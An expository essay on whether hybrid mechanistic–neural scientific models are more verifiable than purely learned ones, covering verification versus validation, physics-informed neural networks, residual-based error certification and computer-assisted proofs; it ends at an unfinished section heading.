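# Whether hybrid mechanistic and learned models are easier to verify than purely neural ones

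## Hybrid models and what it means to check one

A hybrid model simulates a real system partly with known scientific equations and partly with a component fitted to data, usually a neural network. Climate scientists, hydrologists, pharmacologists and process engineers all build them. The equations might express conservation of mass or the rate at which a body clears a drug. The network approximates what the equations leave out, such as clouds too small for a climate model's grid.

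Hybrids often need less data than a network on its own, but much of their appeal is about trust. In *AI for Science*, a report on a seminar about joining data-driven and mechanistic modelling, Berens, Cranmer and colleagues (2023) argued that physical structure makes a model "more interpretable to the domain scientists and more reliable in its predictions". This matters for science done with AI because people who did not build a model have to decide whether to believe its output. Verifiability is how far an outsider can check a claim, and how much effort that takes. Whether a hybrid is more verifiable than a network alone depends heavily on where in the model the network is.

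### One equation, four places for a network

Treat the land that drains into a river as one big store of water. The amount in store, $S$, changes according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = P - E - Q,$$

where $P$ is the rain and snow coming in, $E$ is evaporation and $Q$ is the flow out to the river, all in millimetres per day. This is bookkeeping, and nobody seriously disputes it. It is also incomplete, because it gives no value for $Q$ until somebody supplies a rule.

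A mechanistic model takes the rule from theory or long experience. A common choice is $Q = kS$, where the outflow $Q$ is proportional to the stored water $S$. With $k = 0.1$ per day, roughly a tenth of the water leaves each day, and in a dry spell without evaporation the flow falls in proportion to $e^{-kt}$. Every symbol represents something in the landscape. A purely learned model has no such equation. Its builder trains a network on decades of weather and river records to map recent weather to today's flow. The network may predict the flow very well, but it doesn't solve a water balance, and nothing in its structure prevents total outflow over a decade from exceeding total rainfall.

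A hybrid model keeps the balance equation and uses a neural network for some of the rest of the model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the general form as a known function from established theory plus an unknown function learned from observations. A differential equation that contains both is called a universal differential equation. Designs that fit this general form can have very different properties.

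The loosest of them use the balance only during training. A network produces $S$, $E$ and $Q$ directly, and the training objective adds a penalty on the square of the imbalance, $dS/dt - P + E + Q$. Specialists call this imbalance the residual, and a law imposed by penalty a soft constraint. The trained network can still violate the law where a small imbalance improves the fit. But anyone who has the model can compute the residual at any moment without new measurements of the river.

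A designer who wants no imbalance at all can have the network produce only $S$ and $E$, and let ordinary code compute the outflow as the remainder, $Q = P - E - dS/dt$. This hard constraint makes the water balance hold for any network weights, even before training, but it doesn't ensure that the outflow is correct. If the network gets storage right but puts evaporation one millimetre a day too low, the outflow comes out one millimetre a day too high and the water still balances. Computing the imbalance was useful when it was only a penalty, but here it is zero by construction and gives no information about the river.

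The network can also take over the outflow rule itself:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = P - E - N(S, T),$$

where $N$ is a network that takes in storage and, say, air temperature $T$. A numerical solver steps the equation forward, and training adjusts $N$ until the computed flow matches the river gauge. An outsider can plot $N$ against storage and judge whether the curve makes sense (no outflow from an empty store, more from a fuller one). The trouble is that $N$ is flexible enough to cover for mistakes elsewhere. The equation above has no separate store for snow. A network that receives air temperature can learn to hold water back in cold weather and release it in spring, so the river record fits nicely while the curve that looks like soil drainage is partly snowmelt. This is compensation: the learned component absorbs an error in the mechanistic part, and the predictions give no sign of it.

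In its narrowest role, the network supplies only the rate $k$ in a fixed outflow formula, $Q = k(x)\,S$, where $x$ stands for soil, slope and vegetation. If the code forces $k$ to be positive, outflow is zero when the store $S$ is empty and never negative. Because $k$ has a unit and a physical meaning, a hydrologist can also compare it with how fast the river recedes in dry weather. But the linear formula may be wrong, in which case the fitted $k$ will compensate and mask the error. There is also the problem of identifiability, which is whether the data could determine a single value of $k$ at all.

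Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the same arrangement for a bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow. Mass balances and reaction proportions are fixed equations, and the cells' growth rate is a learned function of concentration and temperature. They also list a design that runs the two parts in parallel and adds a learned correction to the mechanistic output. In the water example, that correction would come after the balance equation, so the corrected flow would no longer satisfy the equation. Samadi and Schuppert complain that the field describes hybrids by their architecture and training objective, which leaves no common basis for comparing or verifying them. They propose keeping hard physical laws formally separate from anything learned, because how strictly a law binds the model should not depend on how much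 data was collected. Their complaint seems fair, since "physics-based" could describe every one of the designs above, even though an outsider can check quite different things in each.

### Verification and validation

Computational scientists distinguish verification, which establishes that the code solves its stated equations correctly, from validation, which establishes that the model describes the real system well enough for a stated use. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, describe verification as "solving the equations correctly" and validation as "solving the correct equations".

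The standard verification test for a solver is the method of manufactured solutions, and it runs backwards from what one might expect. Instead of posing a problem and looking for the answer, the tester invents the answer and works out which problem it solves. For the water store with $Q = 0.1S$, pick $S^*(t) = 50 + 10\sin t$. Substituting this into the balance shows that the net input must have been

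$$P - E = 10\cos t + 5 + \sin t.$$

This input is sometimes negative, which is unrealistic as weather but mathematically valid. The tester feeds it to the code and compares the computed storage with $S^*$, then runs a convergence test by halving the time step and repeating the comparison. In theory, the error should fall to half for a first-order method and to a quarter for a second-order method. If a second-order code only halves its error, either it has a bug or the steps are still too coarse, and the tester has to find out which.

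Neural networks have no equally clean convergence test, for reasons that Jakeman and colleagues explain. Outside certain special classes of problem, no theorem gives the rate at which a network's error should fall, so the tester has no expected rate to compare with the measured one. It is also less clear how to refine a network than how to halve a time step, because adding training data leaves open how much wider or deeper the network should become. Training is also a search that can settle on a poor solution, so the error often levels off however much data is added. Some older learned methods, such as Gaussian processes, do have enough theory for convergence tests.

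As substitutes, Jakeman and colleagues recommend that developers retrain on different samples of the data and from different random starting points, and report how much the error varies. Developers should also generate artificial data from a network whose settings they know, and check whether training recovers those settings or at least the same predictions. Jakeman and colleagues consider it insufficient to measure error only on data held back from training, as most people do, because this does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model.

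Part of the older test works for a hybrid. With the network frozen, the tester can invent a solution $S^*$, compute the input it requires as $dS^*/dt + N(S^*)$ (holding temperature fixed), and run the convergence test on the solver, provided the network's output is smooth enough for the theory to apply. A pass means that the code correctly integrates the equation with this particular network in it, but the code can pass even if the network describes drainage very badly.

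Data for validation is scarce where it is most needed. Jakeman and colleagues use a hybrid model of Greenland's Humboldt Glacier as their running example. The modellers calibrate it on the speed of the ice surface, validate it on how the grounding line (where the glacier begins to float) has moved over the past decade, and then use it to predict the glacier's mass in 2100. Each step has less data than the one before, and the last has none. Jakeman and colleagues do see an advantage for hybrids in that last step. They write that researchers have made progress in quantifying extrapolation error for models that combine reliable equations with less reliable embedded parts, while purely learned models still need significant research.

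*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) works out the argument for such composite models in detail. An embedded part has its own range of tested conditions, which differs from the range for the whole. In the paper's example, an engineer wants to predict how a new building behaves under loads nobody has applied to it. The formula for how its material stretches, however, depends only on local conditions such as strain and temperature. If those stay within the range covered by laboratory tests, the formula interpolates even though the building is new. The engineer can check this afterwards by searching the computed solution for places where the material went out of range. A network that maps building plans straight to deflections has no such inner variable to inspect.

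The other half of the argument concerns where to put the uncertainty. Statisticians commonly add an error term to the model's output and fit it to the observations. For the water store, that would correct river flow but wouldn't help estimate the water left in the ground, because there are no measurements of that water to fit a correction to. Oliver and colleagues put the error term inside the equation, on the embedded formula that causes the error. The balance then carries the uncertainty to both river flow and storage, and measurements of river flow constrain the estimate of storage.

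### Four premises

The case for hybrids as the more checkable kind of model comes down to four premises:

1. Scientists have tested the mechanistic part independently of the model in question.
2. The learned part has a confined role, and someone can test it separately.
3. The combination keeps the guarantees that the mechanism had on its own.
4. The available checks reach the claim that somebody is actually making.

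Each can fail while the others hold.

It is easy to accept that conservation of mass has been independently tested, but much harder to accept this of $Q = kS$, which sits in the same model and looks just as much like physics. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their whole procedure takes the reliable theory as given. If that outside knowledge is wrong, or a process is missing that no one has recognised, their tests may not detect it. They illustrate how much depends on such knowledge with a weight on a spring. Newton's second law is beyond doubt there, but the formulas for the spring and for the damper that slows it are only assumptions. The modeller has noisy positions for masses of 1 and 2 and must predict the top speed of a mass of 5. In one version, the modeller has noticed that the damper gets warm as it moves, so its resistance probably changes over time. The modeller could not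 have worked this out from Newton's law and had to learn it by observing the damper.

The best evidence about confinement comes from experiments that exercise one embedded part and little else. Oliver and colleagues arrange tests in a pyramid, with many cheap, well-controlled experiments on single parts at the base and a few expensive ones on something like the full system at the top. The tests at the base are not enough on their own, because a part may depend on a variable that stays constant in the laboratory but varies in the field. Many learned parts never get a laboratory test, because they are trained only as pieces of the whole. *Differentiable Physics-Neural Models enable Learning of Non-Markovian Closures* (2025) describes a hybrid with parts trained this way, a diffusivity (how readily something spreads through space) and a neural correction term, which it learned jointly. The hybrid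 needed less data than its purely learned equivalent and was more physically consistent. Yet even with a training penalty to keep the correction small, the paper describes the two learned parts as "highly under-constrained", meaning that good predictions had not determined what either part was.

Whether guarantees survive the combination is a question with a mathematical answer, at least for conserved quantities. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) gives the condition. If the known equations conserve some quantity $I$, then adding a learned term $N$ changes it over time by

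$$\int \left\langle \frac{\partial I}{\partial x},\, N \right\rangle dt,$$

which vanishes whenever the learned term is unable to change $I$. Split the water store into an upper and a lower layer, and let a network decide how much water, $n$, seeps down. The upper layer changes by $-n$ and the lower by $+n$. Total water has slope 1 with respect to each layer, so the contribution is $-n + n = 0$ for any $n$ whatever. The guarantee is real and costs nothing to check. But it covers only the total. How much water seeps is the whole point of having the network, and conservation leaves that free, along with the course the system takes as a result.

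The retained equations can respond correctly to a change that they represent. *Score-Based Stochastic Closure Modeling via Offline Indirect Learning and Online Data Assimilation* (2026) compared two hybrid fluid models with two purely learned ones that started from similar short-range accuracy. The experimenters then changed the forcing that stirs the fluid and the dissipation that damps it, without retraining any of the models. All four models received the new values, the hybrids through their equations and the purely learned models as inputs. Both hybrids kept lower errors under both changes, and when the forcing changed they reproduced fine structures that the purely learned models smoothed away. This is decent evidence that known terms help when the change is in those terms. The equations would have offered less protection if the change had altered the small-scale behaviour that the learned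 part represents.

Readers are most likely to miss the premise about reach, because a model can pass every available test even if none of them concerns the claim. Oliver and colleagues ask whether the predicted quantity is sensitive to some feature of the model to which the test data were insensitive. For example, a hybrid river model might be tested on ten years of ordinary flows and then used to predict the worst flood of the century. That flood may depend on how the outflow function behaves when the store is nearly full. If the store was never nearly full in those ten years, the tests had no bearing on the flood prediction.

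### Proof, confirmation and adequacy

An older objection applies to mechanistic models as much as to networks. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of proving it true. Such proof is possible only in a closed system, where the symbols have fixed meanings and nothing outside the system can affect it. A piece of mathematics inside a model can meet that standard, but the whole model cannot, because its inputs are incompletely known, its grid averages over finer structure, and the observations rest on assumptions.

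A good fit to the data does not show that a model is correct, because different models can produce the same output and two mistakes can cancel undetectably. Oreskes and colleagues point out that matching an exact solution does not show whether either solution matches reality, so they would call this benchmarking. They also note that when modellers tune a model on half of a record and test it on the other half, they usually end up tuning it on the second half too. They cite a review of five groundwater models that researchers revisited years after the predictions were made, which found that none had accurately predicted the future. This leaves confirmation, which is a matter of degree. The hydrologists Bredehoeft and Konikow had already objected in *Ground-water models* (1993) that calling a model validated gives it, in the public's eyes, an "aura of correctness" that few modellers would claim.

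These points somewhat weaken the case for the mechanistic half of a hybrid, but they don't favour purely learned models, which also have to represent an open world. The worry about cancelling errors is greater when one of the parts is a network, because training adjusts the network to offset errors elsewhere in the model whenever that improves the fit.

The philosopher Wendy Parker replied, in *Model Evaluation* (2020), that modellers should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose instead of trying even to confirm the model itself. They usually know from the start that it is false in places, because they simplified it deliberately. On her account, a model is adequate if a given kind of user, working with a given method in given circumstances (together, a context of use), is very likely to achieve the goal with it, so adequacy depends on more than how well the model matches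 the world. For example, a storm-surge model is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their usual procedure, would nearly always be right about whether the water will pass a danger level in the next 48 hours. Climate scientists already act as though something like this were correct. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some recent climate models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but still used them for certain other variables.

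Adequacy is an achievable goal for validation, but it is hard to reconcile with testing a learned part by itself. Parker notes that a large error in one component need not count against a model if another component reliably compensates for it. The river model whose drainage curve also accounts for snowmelt may be adequate for predicting next week's flow, but it could be badly wrong about the effect of warmer winters, since the snow that its network learned to imitate will behave differently. Parker allows for purposes that include getting the answer for roughly the right reasons. Most scientific claims about mechanisms require this, so a model with compensating errors is inadequate for them even when its forecasts are excellent.

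### Locating an error

Being able to find the faulty part of a model is a separate benefit from the model being right, and climate modellers have long experience of finding such faults. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of understanding of a model. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well the model performed on a test, statistical understanding is knowing which inputs go with which outputs, and component-level understanding is being able to identify the part of the model responsible for a success or a failure.

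One example is CESM2, a large American climate model whose temperature responded too strongly to changes in greenhouse gases. The standard simulations did not expose the fault, but when researchers simulated the last ice age, the model became unstable, which its predecessor had not. Restoring the older scheme for cloud microphysics (how droplets and ice crystals form) made the model stable. This led the researchers to an error in the particle concentrations specified in the newer scheme, which they corrected. An error rate alone would have shown that something was wrong but given little idea where to look.

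O'Loughlin and colleagues admit that diagnosing a model by component does not always work. The parts of a climate model interact so closely that the model's behaviour is not the sum of theirs, a condition that philosophers call fuzzy modularity. Diagnosis by component can also work on purely learned models, which contain no equations of motion. One such weather model, built on the Fourier neural operator, became unstable when run past ten days. Researchers suspected the Fourier transform inside the network, which treats the map as a flat sheet whose edges join up and so mishandles the poles. A version using functions suited to a sphere stayed stable for up to a year. A hybrid is still likely to have more parts that correspond to something in nature, and scientists from outside the project know how to question those parts.

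### What purely learned models also permit

A comparison with hybrids has to include the checks that purely learned models allow. The simplest is a held-out test, in which an outsider runs the model on data not used in training. A much more demanding version is the out-of-sample test, which uses conditions or a period that the training data did not contain, such as the driest years on record or a new river. Neither test requires access to the inside of the model, and both compare a network, a hybrid and a set of equations on equal terms.

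An outsider can also test a trained network with invented inputs. They might double the rain in one week to see whether the predicted river level rises, when, and by how much, or warm a snowy catchment to see whether the predicted spring flood comes earlier. These tests use physical knowledge to check the model without building any into it. Automated methods can also estimate which inputs mattered most to a given prediction. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that these methods approximate the relation between a model's inputs and outputs from outside and do not reveal its internal structure. Their explanations can also conflict, and O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a study in which 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed had met contradictory explanations in their daily work.

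Finally, software can prove limits on a network's output. Because a network is a chain of simple arithmetic, the software can pass a whole range of inputs through it at once. Suppose a tiny network gives outflow as $\max(0,\, 0.2S - 1) + 0.05S$, where $S$ is storage. For any storage between 0 and 100, the first term lies between 0 and 19 and the second between 0 and 5, so the outflow lies between 0 and 24. This holds for every storage in the range, which testing individual values could not establish. The simplest version of the method ignores how the units vary together, so in a network with many layers the ranges tend to widen at each layer, and the proven limits can become too loose to be useful. The limits also apply only to the network's output, which may differ from the river's actual flow.

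All these checks also work on the network inside a hybrid, but a solver feeds the network's output back into its next input, perhaps thousands of times. A limit proved for a single step may therefore barely constrain the state of the store a year later. A purely learned model that steps itself forward has the same difficulty, but one that maps a season's weather directly to today's flow does not, so it is easier to bound in that respect.

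## Physics-informed neural networks: checking a learned solution against its equation

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a neural network trained to approximate the solution of a differential equation. Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis introduced PINNs in 2019, although other researchers had fitted networks to differential equations in the 1990s. A PINN corresponds to the loosest of the water-store designs, in which the equation is only a soft constraint.

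Consider a wave that travels round a ring at constant speed without changing shape. Its height $u(x,t)$ at position $x$ and time $t$ obeys the convection equation

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta \frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0,$$

where $\beta$ is the speed. If the ring has length $2\pi$ and the wave starts as $\sin x$, the exact solution is $\sin(x - \beta t)$. A conventional solver would lay a grid over the ring and compute the heights one time step after another. A PINN takes $x$ and $t$ as inputs and returns a height $u_\theta(x,t)$ directly, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training searches for weights that minimise

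$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_i \big(u_\theta(x_i,0) - \sin x_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_j \big(u_\theta(0,t_j) - u_\theta(2\pi,t_j)\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{N_f}\sum_k \Big(\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial t} + \beta\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial x}\Big)^2_{(x_k,t_k)}.$$

The sums penalise a wrong starting shape, a mismatch where the ring closes, and the residual at a set of interior points, called collocation points. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the residual counts. Measurements of the wave would add another sum for their squared misfit, but this network needs no measurements because the equation, the starting shape and the closed ring already determine the solution.

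The residual contains derivatives of the network, which software computes exactly, up to rounding, by applying the chain rule through each layer in turn (automatic differentiation). For a single-neuron network, $u = a\tanh(wt)$, the software returns the derivative with respect to $t$, $aw(1 - \tanh^2(wt))$. So anyone who has the network and the equation can compute the residual at any point, with little computation and without knowing the true solution. Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, saw this as an advantage over purely data-driven networks, because it gives information about the quality of a solution.

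PINNs deserve only part of the credit for this check. The calculation is possible because the equation is known, and it works equally well on a purely learned network for the same wave, as long as the output is smooth. Training on the residual does make it likely to be small, which matters because a large residual gives an error bound too loose to be useful. For either network, the calculation verifies the solution against the equation, but whether the equation describes the real wave has to be validated separately.

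### Small residuals and large errors

The equation $u' = u$ with $u(0) = 0$ has the solution $u(t) = 0$. If training produces $v(t) = 0.01(e^t - 1)$ instead, the initial condition is satisfied and the residual $v' - v$ is 0.01 at all times, but the error reaches 1.47 by $t = 5$. For the equation $u' = -u$ with the same initial condition, the function with a constant residual of 0.01 is $v(t) = 0.01(1 - e^{-t})$, and its error stays below 0.01.

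What differs is how each equation treats a small mistake. Suppose that $u' = \omega u$, where $\omega$ is the growth rate, and that the network's solution satisfies $v' = \omega v + r(t)$, with $r$ as its residual. Subtracting one from the other gives an equation for the error $\Delta = v - u$, namely $\Delta' = \omega\Delta + r$. Multiplying by $e^{-\omega t}$ and integrating gives

$$\Delta(t) = e^{\omega t}\Delta(0) + \int_0^t e^{\omega(t-s)}\, r(s)\, ds.$$

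A mistake made at time $s$ has the remaining time $t - s$ in which to grow or fade. If the residual never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, then

$$|\Delta(t)| \le e^{\omega t}|\Delta(0)| + \varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\omega t} - 1}{\omega}.$$

For $\omega = 1$ and $t = 5$, the fraction is about 147. Multiplying it by 0.01 gives the 1.47 in the example, so the bound cannot be improved. For $\omega = -1$, the fraction stays below 1. Small errors grow in a chaotic system, and a growth rate of 1 per day would multiply a constant residual by more than a million within two weeks.

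*Prediction error certification for PINNs* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2025) proves a bound of this form for linear partial differential equations, whose unknown varies over space as well as time, with extra terms for errors at the boundary. For heat spreading along a rod of length 1, the growth rate is $-\alpha\pi^2$, where $\alpha$ is the diffusivity. With the paper's value of $\alpha = 0.2$, this is about $-2$, so a constant residual adds at most about half its own size to the error. In the paper's test, the bound stayed above the PINN's true error, but without the boundary terms it would have badly underestimated that error.

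They then tried slow viscous flow past a cylinder in two dimensions, for which there is no known formula for the growth rate. They estimated the rate by building finite-element models of the flow on finer and finer meshes and taking the value the results converged towards, about 0.014. The resulting bound exceeded the difference between the PINN and a finite-element solution. But the bound depends on estimated constants, so it isn't a proof, and a checker has to build much of a conventional solver to compute it.

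### When training fails

PINNs can also fail to solve their equation. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained PINNs on the wave equation above, with at least ten runs per setting. The average relative error was 75 per cent at $\beta = 20$, 89.7 per cent at 30 and 96.1 per cent at 40. The error also reached 93.5 per cent in one setting of a reaction-diffusion equation, which describes a substance that spreads while it grows towards a limit.

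The researchers attributed the failure to optimisation, arguing that the residual penalty made the loss so rugged that training got stuck at a high value. Adjusting $\lambda$ did not fix this. To show that the network could represent the solution, they trained it first at a low speed, then raised the speed in stages, starting each stage from the previous weights. This curriculum training cut the error at $\beta = 30$ to 2.0 per cent. For the reaction-diffusion equation, they trained on one short stretch of time and used its end as the start of the next, which cut the error from 93.5 to 2.4 per cent. In effect, this brings back the time-stepping of a conventional solver.

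*PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) describes a failure that is harder to spot than a network stuck at a high loss. At $\beta = 50$, the network returned zero around the ring for most of the time interval. Zero satisfies the convection equation exactly, so the network violated the equation only near the start, where it had to bring the initial wave down to zero. Even there, the residual was small at the collocation points and large between them. The training loss was therefore low, but the loss at 10,000 fresh random points was high, which exposed the failure without any reference to the true solution.

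One remedy is to penalise the slope of the residual as well as its size, so that the residual can't dip at each collocation point and rise again in between. Combined with double-precision arithmetic, this reduced the relative error on the convection equation to about 0.0005 per cent with 800 points. The best earlier method, which used double precision alone, had an error of 0.7 per cent with 10,403 points. Double precision alone was also sensitive to the number of points. On a standard vibrating-string equation, it worked with 10,201 interior points but failed with 144.

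Each diagnosis is probably right for some equations. Andersen and Matsubara themselves found that for the Allen–Cahn equation, which models how alloys separate, the loss at training points and at fresh points stalled together in single precision, as one would expect if the optimiser caused the failure. Later methods have largely fixed the 2021 failures on these textbook benchmarks. A checker should still ask for the loss at fresh points, which takes almost no extra computation.

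### From sampled points to a whole domain

Checking a PINN at fresh points can also miss large errors. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023), Eiras, Bibi and colleagues examined a published PINN for the diffusion-sorption equation, which engineers use to model how contaminants move through groundwater. The largest squared residual they found was 0.0011 with 10,000 random points and 21.09 with a million. The network violated its equation badly in a region so small that none of the 10,000 points fell inside it.

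*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The equation is $f(x) = 0$, and the candidate solution equals 0 at $n$ evenly spaced test points and 1 everywhere between them. For any number of test points, such a function has zero residual at all of them but is wrong almost everywhere. A limit on the slope of the residual rules this out. If the slope along a line never exceeds $K$ and the sample points are a distance $h$ apart, the residual between them can exceed the largest sampled value by at most $Kh/2$.

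Software can also bound the residual over the whole domain directly. The small outflow example earlier used the method of passing ranges through a network, which Eiras and colleagues extended to the network's derivatives. Their program bounds each layer above and below with linear functions, combines these into bounds on the residual, and then splits the domain wherever the proven bound is furthest from the sampled values. For the diffusion-sorption network it proved that the squared residual never exceeds 21.34, so the million-point sample had come close to the true maximum.

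Certifying a network can take far more computing time than training it. On a laptop, Eiras and colleagues trained a network to solve Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow with one space dimension, in 13 minutes. Certifying its residual took 280,000 seconds, or more than three days. The diffusion-sorption certificate took about four weeks. These certificates bound the residual, not the solution error, and a large residual can also be misleading. Their Allen–Cahn network had a squared residual of nearly 11 at its worst point, but its mean solution error was only about 0.008.

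Mukherjee and colleagues supplied the missing step by multiplying a certified residual by a stability constant, a number that limits how far the error can exceed the residual for a given equation. In the worked example above, the stability constant is the fraction $(e^{\omega t} - 1)/\omega$. They compared the resulting bounds with errors measured against exact or conventional numerical solutions:

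| Equation | Certified error bound | Measured error | Longest certification step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 2,705 s |
| Wave, one dimension | 0.00047 | 0.00025 | 2,064 s |
| Allen–Cahn, one dimension | 0.041 | 0.022 | 2,691 s |
| Linear elasticity, two dimensions | 0.0155 | 0.0106 | 4,783 s |

These bounds are tight, all within a factor of about 2.3 of the measured error. They are much looser for the Van der Pol oscillator, a system of two ordinary differential equations, where they were over 50 times the measured error in the mildest case and 190 times in the stiffest. The choice of $\rho$, the strength of the reaction term, also helped in the Allen–Cahn equation, where a small disturbance grows at a rate of at most $\rho$. Mukherjee and colleagues used $\rho = 1$, which allows growth by a factor of 2.7 per unit of time. Eiras and colleagues had used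 $\rho = 5$, which allows growth by a factor of 148.

Other recent work is on a similar scale. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) gives algorithms for rigorous error bounds and demonstrates them on the heat and wave equations. *Learn and Verify* (2026) trains networks to produce two functions, one below the true solution and one above it, then proves these bounds with interval arithmetic, which represents each number as a range wide enough to cover rounding error. The proof is valid regardless of how the two functions were found. These problems are small by engineering standards, and no work of this kind has verified a solution for anything close to a three-dimensional turbulent flow.

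### A checker that ignores where the answer came from

*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) took that independence further on a problem from heart treatment. The task is to compute the electrical impedance between a grounded boundary and a metal electrode touching heart muscle under blood. Any solver may submit an answer if it supplies both a voltage field with the correct values at the electrode and the ground, and a current field that conserves charge exactly.

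Two principles of physics then give lower and upper limits on the true impedance. Among all voltages with the right boundary values, the true one dissipates the least power, so any other overestimates how easily current flows and gives a lower limit on the impedance. For example, put 1 volt across two 1-ohm resistors in series. The true voltage at the midpoint is 0.5, and the power is 0.5 watts. A guess of 0.6 gives 0.52 watts, so the impedance must be at least $1/0.52 = 1.92$ ohms, and its true value is 2. The current field gives an upper limit in much the same way. Dovelos's checker computes both limits with arithmetic that accounts for rounding, without inspecting the solver.

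He first made five versions of a correct conventional program, each with a one-line bug. All five passed a mesh study, which tests convergence on successively finer grids, because a solver converges just as well on the wrong equation. The certificate detected all five bugs. One of them, a boundary left insulated when it should have been grounded, had shifted the impedance by only 0.2 per cent.

Dovelos trained small networks on conventional solutions, with no equation in the training loss, to predict the weights of a few precomputed field patterns. Because the patterns respect the boundary values and conserve charge, every prediction had a valid certificate. Within the training range, the proven intervals for the impedance were at most 0.0021 per cent wide. Outside it, they widened to between 0.3 and 25 per cent but still contained the true value in all 14 tests, whereas statistical intervals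 calibrated to cover 90 per cent of cases contained it in none. A purely learned model can therefore be checked thoroughly when its outputs have the right form and the equation they should satisfy is known.

Low error in the predicted field was not enough to make those intervals useful. A Fourier neural operator, a larger network that predicts the whole field point by point, had a median error of 0.36 millivolts on a 1-volt field, yet its intervals were more than a thousand times as wide as the impedance itself. The grid cells near the electrode are one nanometre thick, so an error of 0.1 millivolts across one of them creates a false electric field of 100,000 volts per metre. Retraining a larger version of the network on the error in energy, with a better-shaped output mesh, reduced the widths to between 0.57 and 0.84 per cent inside the training range. The two-sided bound is available because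 the problem is linear, steady and symmetric about an axis. A time-dependent nonlinear flow has no similarly convenient pair of principles from which to derive one.

### Learned solutions as the start of a proof

In pure mathematics, a sufficiently accurate learned solution can become the raw material for a theorem. The method is easiest to see with a number. Suppose that somebody proposes 1.414 as a solution of $x^2 = 2$. The residual is $1.414^2 - 2$, about $-0.0006$. Write the true solution as $1.414 + w$. Then $w$ must satisfy

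$$w = \frac{0.0006 - w^2}{2.828}.$$

For any $w$ between $-0.00043$ and $0.00043$, the right-hand side also lies in that range, and it changes far more slowly than $w$ does. A standard theorem then guarantees exactly one solution in the range, so an exact root exists within 0.00043 of the guess. The proof doesn't depend on who or what produced the guess.

The same argument works for differential equations, with functions in place of numbers. Let $\varepsilon$ be a proven bound on the residual. Let $A$ bound how strongly the equation, linearised around the approximate solution, turns a residual into an error, and let $C$ bound the quadratic term that the linearisation drops. If

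$$4A^2C\varepsilon < 1,$$

then a true solution exists within $2A\varepsilon$ of the approximate one. For $A = 1{,}000$ and $C = 1$, the residual must be below $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ everywhere, which is why proofs of this kind need far more precision than engineering does.

*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), by Google DeepMind and collaborators, aimed for that precision. A singularity is a point at which a quantity such as a velocity gradient becomes infinite in finite time, and mathematicians want to know whether the equations of fluid flow allow it. In many candidate cases the solution repeats one profile on ever smaller scales, so after rescaling the task is to find a fixed profile. These profiles are unstable, so the slightest disturbance pushes a simulation away from them, and stepping forward in time would require extreme precision. A PINN can search for the profile directly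 by minimising the equation's residual. With specially designed networks and a high-precision optimiser, the team found new families of unstable singularities in the Boussinesq equations for buoyant flow and in an equation for flow through porous rock. For some solutions of a third, simpler model, they came close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic.

A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), improved the handling of steep profiles and confirmed a fourth unstable solution for the porous-rock equation. *Singularity Formation* (2026) describes PINNs for unbounded domains that reached a loss four digits smaller than in earlier work on the Boussinesq equations. These projects report numerical solutions precise enough to give a small $\varepsilon$. A theorem also requires proven values of $A$ and $C$, which come from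 mathematical analysis of the equation around the profile, not from training a better network.

Still, this is the best case for PINNs as a checkable form of AI science, because once a computer-assisted proof is complete, nobody has to trust the network, its training or the people who ran it. It is also unusually favourable, because pure mathematics studies the equation itself rather than a physical system that the equation might describe wrongly.

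### Weak baselines

Whether a learned solver is worth checking depends on what it offers over a conventional one. In 2024 Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed machine learning for the equations of fluid flow and attributed overoptimism in the field to weak baselines and reporting biases. A comparison has a weak baseline if the conventional method is needlessly slow or if the two methods reach different accuracies. Hillebrecht and Unger, who work on making PINNs trustworthy, concede that researchers have yet to show the practical benefits of neural networks over classical methods for such systems, and that some dispute those benefits.

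The groundwater network shows how a speed comparison can mislead when a network's output doesn't satisfy the equation. Eiras and colleagues cite it in their introduction as evidence of speed, because a conventional solver takes 59.83 seconds per solution and the PINN takes 0.0027 seconds, which is more than 10,000 times faster. The same network's squared residual turned out to exceed 21.

Dovelos makes a fairer comparison. On the triangular mesh, a standard finite-element package computed both the voltage and the current in 0.7 seconds. The best neural operator took 0.27 seconds, after about two hours of training. The network's proven intervals were around 0.6 to 0.8 per cent wide, against roughly two parts in 100 million for the package. Checking also takes time. For the small networks that predicted pattern weights, a prediction took about a millisecond and its certificate about a second.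 Certifying every answer would therefore remove most of the speed that made the network attractive. Learned solvers may do better on problems where conventional solvers are slow, but rigorous bounds are also hardest to get for those problems.

### Composing solvers so that failures have an address

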